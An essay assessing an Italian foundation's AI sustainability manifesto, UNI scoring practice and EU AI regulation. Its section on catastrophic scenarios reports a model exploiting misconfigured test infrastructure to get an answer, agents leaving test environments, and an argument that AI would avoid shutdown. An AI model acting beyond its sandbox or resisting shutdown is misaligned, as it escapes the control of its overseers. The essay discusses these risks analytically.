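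Epifani does take other risks seriously. At the Senate launch of a project to support people with difficulties, he told the news agency Adnkronos that AI is not only something to fear, but using it requires deep awareness of its risks, particularly those involving data and privacy.

### Can AI produce anything new?

The claim that AI invents nothing was already questionable in 2023. The manifesto defines AI as technology that shows human abilities such as reasoning and creativity, and the paper lists drug discovery among AI's uses.

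Within three months the claim was plainly false. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with an automatic checker. It found a larger cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known of. A later DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. In 2026 AI systems proved open mathematical conjectures.

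A defender could reply that the systems only recombined known mathematics, but human mathematicians do that too, and their results still count as new. Models may well learn statistical patterns from existing text, but it is wrong to infer from this that they cannot produce anything new.

At a Fondazione Bassetti event in October 2025, Epifani defined intelligence as the capacity to understand, reason and solve problems, and above all to give meaning to experience. By that definition, he said, AI only appears intelligent. This position is harder to refute than his earlier one, because no proof can settle whether a machine gives meaning to anything. But the definition is a poor guide to danger, because software can break into a computer network whether or not the break-in means anything to it.

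### Do the scenarios have a scientific basis?

A fair test of whether catastrophic AI scenarios have a "scientific basis" is whether there are serious arguments for them and whether anyone has observed any of the steps in them. AI has not caused a global catastrophe, but requiring that as evidence would be less fair, because no disaster could meet that standard before it first happened.

The arguments are older than the position paper. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off a rapid series of improvements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) draws on both to analyse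 the risk to humanity's existence. In *l'intelligenza artificiale è un rischio per la sopravvivenza dell'umanità?*, a message to an Italian mailing list, Barbera pointed readers to Yoshua Bengio's essay on how rogue AIs might arise, published four months before the foundation went to parliament. Bengio's standing as one of the pioneers of modern AI doesn't make the argument right, but it does make it odd to treat the whole subject as science fiction.

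Since then, one of the steps has happened on a small scale. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test infrastructure and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the answer. In 2026 AI agents got out of their test environments. These incidents show that AI systems can act outside the limits their developers set, which the worrying scenarios require and which one would not expect of a mere "correlator". They are still a long way from human extinction, and they don't establish how likely it is.

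The paper is more convincing when it argues against confident predictions of catastrophe in the medium term, since nobody can reliably estimate when one would happen or how likely it is. But the same uncertainty rules out confident dismissal. The manifesto calls for safeguards in proportion to the scale of the risk, and a very large harm can deserve attention even when it is improbable.

### Does the fear distract from other harms?

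The complaint that fear of catastrophe distracts from bias and privacy doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. Even if AI could one day threaten humanity, a biased algorithm that refuses someone a loan does harm now, and politicians have limited time. But the paper offers no evidence that this distraction happens. One could check parliamentary debates or research budgets to see whether attention to one concern grew as attention to the other shrank.

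The two concerns also share some remedies. The manifesto asks for secure systems and for people to be able to step in and change what an AI system is doing. Both a bank customer facing an algorithm's mistaken loan decision and an engineer whose agent has left its test environment need this kind of human intervention.

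## What responsible AI design and regulation should require

The Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale's *Manifesto per la Sostenibilità Digitale dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) and its attached position paper are mostly about the features an AI system needs to count as sustainable, rather than jobs or catastrophe. Epifani presented both on 27 September 2023 to the Chamber of Deputies' committee on productive activities, commerce and tourism, during its inquiry into AI and Italian industry.

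An interdisciplinary working group wrote the position paper. Epifani's slides credit nine collaborators: four from companies (MM, Enel, the gas distributor Italgas and ACI Informatica), two from universities (Sapienza and Salento) and three from the foundation. The slides list none of them as representing a trade union, consumer group or environmental group.

### The twelve characteristics

The manifesto requires twelve characteristics, which fall into four groups:

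- **Rights, privacy, transparency and non-discrimination.** Designers must respect human dignity and fundamental rights from the start, and users must have full control of their data. Developers must be open about training data, sources and algorithms. Systems must not treat people unequally, whether because of biased data or because of design choices.
- **Security, interoperability, portability and accessibility.** Systems must be verifiably secure at every stage and use open standards instead of creating new "walled gardens". Users must be able to export their data, including non-personal data, and move it to another system. People with disabilities must have equal access.
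- **Revocation, recognisability and proportionality.** People must be able to step in and change what an AI system does. Users must know when they are dealing with AI, and AI products must carry a clear label. Controls and regulation must be in proportion to the risk.
- **Energy efficiency.** Designers must consider the environmental impact of both training and use.

The position paper adds fifteen criteria for judging an AI product. Some repeat the characteristics, while others raise new issues, such as monopoly, the responsibility of whoever profits from a system, and harm to vulnerable ecosystems. Two criteria, a critical attitude to technology and education about it, describe people and can't be used to rate a product. The manifesto promises human control, but the position paper guarantees it only for generative AI of medium or high risk.

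The working group insists that a system's rating depends on how people use it. It contrasts using AI to make a picture in the style of Rembrandt, to screen moles for cancer, and to fake a video of an attack on the Pentagon. This is Epifani's principle that no technology is sustainable in itself, applied to design.

### The link to the Sustainable Development Goals

The position paper sorts the 17 SDGs into three groups and maps the characteristics onto them.

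| Group of goals | Examples of the links |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing and social sustainability | Non-discrimination supports gender equality (SDG 5); interoperability lets health systems exchange data quickly and save lives (SDG 3) |
| Innovation and environmental sustainability | AI finds water leaks and makes industry more energy-efficient (SDGs 6 and 7); better traffic management cuts emissions (SDG 11) |
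| Peace, justice and strong institutions | Impartial algorithms support fair decisions (SDG 16); education about AI supports partnerships (SDG 17) |

The links in the middle row differ from the others because they concern jobs a system does, such as finding leaks, rather than characteristics it has, such as non-discrimination. A leak finder could have all twelve characteristics and still miss most leaks. The map therefore mixes the question of whether a system is well made with the question of whether it does any good.

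The working group also writes that the links in its table "unequivocally" confirm AI's central role in the environmental goals. But the group's members filled in the table themselves, so it can only reflect what they already thought.

### What a leak finder would have to do

The paper mentions leak detection without working through it. Suppose a utility has an AI system that reads flow and pressure sensors and tells repair crews where to dig. The manifesto's wording would require roughly the following:

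| Characteristic | Requirement for the leak finder |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Never cut off a household's water because of an alert alone |
| Privacy | Collect only the household data it needs, and give customers control of it |
| Transparency | Disclose the training data and explain why it flagged a pipe |
| Non-discrimination | Work as well in poor districts with few sensors as in rich ones |
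| Security | Keep intruders from reading network data or faking alerts |
| Interoperability | Work with other suppliers' sensors and maps |
| Portability | Let the utility take its records to a competitor |
| Accessibility | Have an interface that technicians with disabilities can use |
| Revocation | Let an engineer overrule an alert |
| Recognisability | Mark which alerts and customer letters come from AI |
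| Proportionality | Face stricter controls if it closes valves than if it only gives advice |
| Energy efficiency | Use no larger a model than the job needs |

This list is useful for a utility drawing up a contract. Interoperability and portability are easy to forget, and a utility that leaves them out may find after five years that it can't change supplier.

The requirements also conflict. Leaks are easiest to spot at night, when people use little water, so household meters that report every 15 minutes help find them. But the same readings reveal when a family is asleep or on holiday. Publishing details of the water network would make the system more transparent but would also help saboteurs.

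Good design can remove some of these conflicts. A meter on the pipe that feeds a whole district measures the night flow without revealing what any one family does, although it locates leaks less precisely. The manifesto would be more helpful if it told designers to look for such solutions first.

For a system that manages electricity demand (SDG 7), revocation matters more. If it switches off heat pumps when the grid is overloaded, someone who is ill at home needs to be able to switch the heating back on. If too many people did so at once, the grid would stay overloaded, and the manifesto doesn't say who should then have priority.

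### Missing scores and thresholds

According to the position paper, its criteria establish a rating scale, and the map allows comparisons to be as objective as possible. The numbers in its main table are supposed to show how relevant each characteristic is to the goals, but the paper doesn't explain how the group arrived at them. It also sets no thresholds, so a utility can't tell how much explanation makes a leak finder transparent, or how much electricity would make it inefficient.

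Like Epifani's slides, the paper lacks a rule for resolving conflicts. Under its approach, choices should fit each organisation's values and objectives, which in practice lets a company decide that its own system's weak points matter least. That may be acceptable for internal planning, but customers and regulators couldn't rely on the result.

### The UNI reference practice

On 6 July 2023, two months before the hearing, Italy's standards body UNI published a more concrete method, *Sostenibilità digitale*, which sets out requirements and indicators for digital transformation projects. Epifani led its development, and six of the nine collaborators on his parliamentary slides were among its experts. LineaEDP quotes him calling it the first document developed at European level for assessing the digital sustainability of such projects.

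In his essay for ENEA, Epifani miscites the document as "UNI137:2024". The document itself and UNI's webinar flyer, *Misurare la sostenibilità digitale* (2023), both show that it is UNI/PdR 147:2023.

The document is a reference practice, not a national standard. It records what the signatory organisation, here the foundation, considers good practice. UNI produces it through a quick process limited to the authors, and then has five years to turn it into a standards document or withdraw it.

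The 2023 version has 58 indicators covering 11 of the 17 SDGs. Most are questions that a project manager answers yes or no, for example:

- Can the software run on cheap devices and slow networks?
- Did the team consider an energy-efficient programming language?
- Has the team avoided buying more computing capacity than it needs?
- Is the application free of discriminatory content?

Others concern pay, health cover and the number of women on the team. So the practice mainly measures how responsibly an organisation builds and runs a project. Its example is a two-year, €1 million project in which a utility company builds an AI platform to handle data from sensors and smart meters. The platform does well on social goals, energy and climate. The example doesn't show how much energy or water the platform saves, and clean water (SDG 6) isn't among the eleven goals.

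### A formula with weights

A revised draft, UNI's *Sostenibilità digitale* (2025), was open for comment until 17 April 2025, with a warning that the final text might differ. It cuts the indicators to 50, adds rules for third-party certification and provides something that Epifani's essay lacks, a formula with explicit weights:

Impact = (0.2 × I1) + (0.8 × I2)

I1 is the share of 16 selected indicators that the project meets. I2 is the average of its scores on all 17 SDGs. For each goal, a project earns 0.1 for having an impact, 0.3 if the company has formally committed to the goal, 0.3 if someone plans to calculate the impact, and 0.3 if the digital solution contributes to it. A project with no impact on a goal scores zero for it.

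Suppose the leak finder meets 12 of the 16 indicators, so I1 is 0.75, and earns full marks on clean water but affects no other goal. I2 is then 1/17, or about 0.06, and the total is about 0.20. An app that meets the same 12 indicators and earns full marks for slight effects on eight goals gets a total of about 0.53.

The score depends on how many goals a project affects, not on how large the effects are. A leak-detection system that saves a million cubic metres of water scores the same as one that saves a few litres. If the utility had made no commitment on water and planned no calculation, its score for that goal would be 0.4 instead of 1. Managers could then raise it to 1 by making the commitment and planning the calculation, without repairing any more pipes. The surrounding text refers to positive effects, but the scoring question is only whether the project has "an impact", without specifying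 that it must be positive.

The draft also proposes measuring energy per user session, which is a project's total electricity use divided by its number of sessions. If a service goes from 10,000 sessions on 1,000 kWh to 20,000 sessions on 1,500 kWh, the figure improves from 0.1 to 0.075 kWh, while total consumption rises by half. This is the rebound effect again, and it would look like progress on this indicator. The measure suits a leak finder even less, because a leak finder runs day and night with hardly any users.

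Still, a published formula improves on an undefined "balancing" of effects, because anyone can see these faults and propose better weights. The most valuable change would be to replace the points for planning a calculation with the result of Epifani's counterfactual test, which neither version bases the score on.

### Digital sovereignty

As context for these criteria, Epifani stated in the 2023 slides that Europe has a "conservative" approach, that Italy has no digital sovereignty over AI, and that small Italian firms will mainly be users of AI services. He did not define "conservative" or "sovereignty" in the slides.

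In its earlier policy paper, Fondazione per la Sostenibilità Digitale is clearer about data sovereignty. It asks for policies that stop anyone, Italian or foreign, from accessing public data without the owner's authorisation. It also wants public bodies to avoid depending on a single supplier and to choose cloud providers that keep data in the EU or in countries with adequate guarantees.

Sovereignty over AI itself would also require control of models and computers. Italy has made a start with Minerva, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, which researchers at Sapienza trained on 1.5 trillion words using the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Giuseppe De Pietro describes Minerva in the same issue of ENEA's magazine as Epifani's essay. He heads FAIR, the research foundation behind the model. FAIR received €114.5 million from the ministry of universities and research.

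If most Italian firms will use AI rather than build it, a national model may matter less to them than the freedom to change supplier. A furniture maker who can move records and settings from one AI service to another has some protection against price rises, wherever the services come from. Interoperability and portability would give small firms that freedom, and would cost much less than competing with the largest American models. The manifesto similarly advises Italian researchers not to chase foreign models that are hard to replicate.

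### Too many rules?

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk. In the water example, a system that monitors pressure to keep the supply safe can count as high-risk, while one that only shows a crew where to dig probably doesn't. Giorgio Graditi, ENEA's director general, defends this approach in the ENEA magazine as a way to govern technology without excessive restrictions.

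Epifani partly supports the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Act, Epifani* (Feleppa, 2026), an interview published by the news site Affaritaliani on 3 August 2026. According to its summary, he approves of the protections on transparency and high-risk systems but thinks the real problem is Europe's industrial gap with the United States and China. The headline attributes to him a complaint of "too many rules and too little investment" from Brussels.

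The first half of that complaint does not fit well with his foundation's own proposals. The AI Act includes transparency, human control, labelling and proportionality, and the manifesto adds requirements on interoperability and portability. The earlier policy paper proposes binding environmental conditions for public data centres. If legislators made all twelve characteristics compulsory for every system, companies would face more rules than they do now.

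Epifani could reply that good principles don't all have to be laws. The position paper says the principles shouldn't become prohibitions that weaken the technology, and the policy paper asks for a single code to simplify Italy's rules on digital sustainability. That is reasonable, but it requires deciding which of the twelve principles should be legal duties, which the manifesto doesn't do.

### Rules, money and the gap

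One argument against regulation is that the fixed costs of compliance fall hardest on small firms. If complying with a rule costs €100,000, that is a tenth of the budget of a €1 million project but a thousandth of a €100 million one. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that an earlier EU law on data protection drove about a third of apps off Google's app store and halved the entry of new ones. Some of those apps may have been bad for privacy, but a fall of that size probably included useful products too.

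The argument that investment, rather than regulation, explains Europe's lag in AI rests partly on timing. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* lists 61 notable AI models from American institutions in 2023 and 21 from EU institutions. The AI Act came into force only in August 2024, so it can't have caused that gap unless companies acted in anticipation of it. The 2025 edition reports private AI investment in 2024 of $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom.

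Lighter rules don't seem to be enough to attract investment. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet it attracted only a twenty-fourth as much private AI investment as America, whose economy is about eight times as large. Strict rules also don't always keep a country from building strong models. China regulates public chatbots, and its companies make the best open-weight models.

The two explanations overlap, since rules can deter investors. Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), lists as causes both burdensome regulation and a shortage of capital for technology companies trying to grow. On this evidence, the second half of Epifani's complaint is the stronger one, because lack of investment explains more of the existing gap. Regulation could still make it harder for small firms to catch up.

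An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). So the high-risk protections that Epifani welcomed in August 2026 were not yet binding. Companies have more time to prepare, but people refused a loan by a biased algorithm must wait longer for protection. The delay also brings no new money for computers, research or training.
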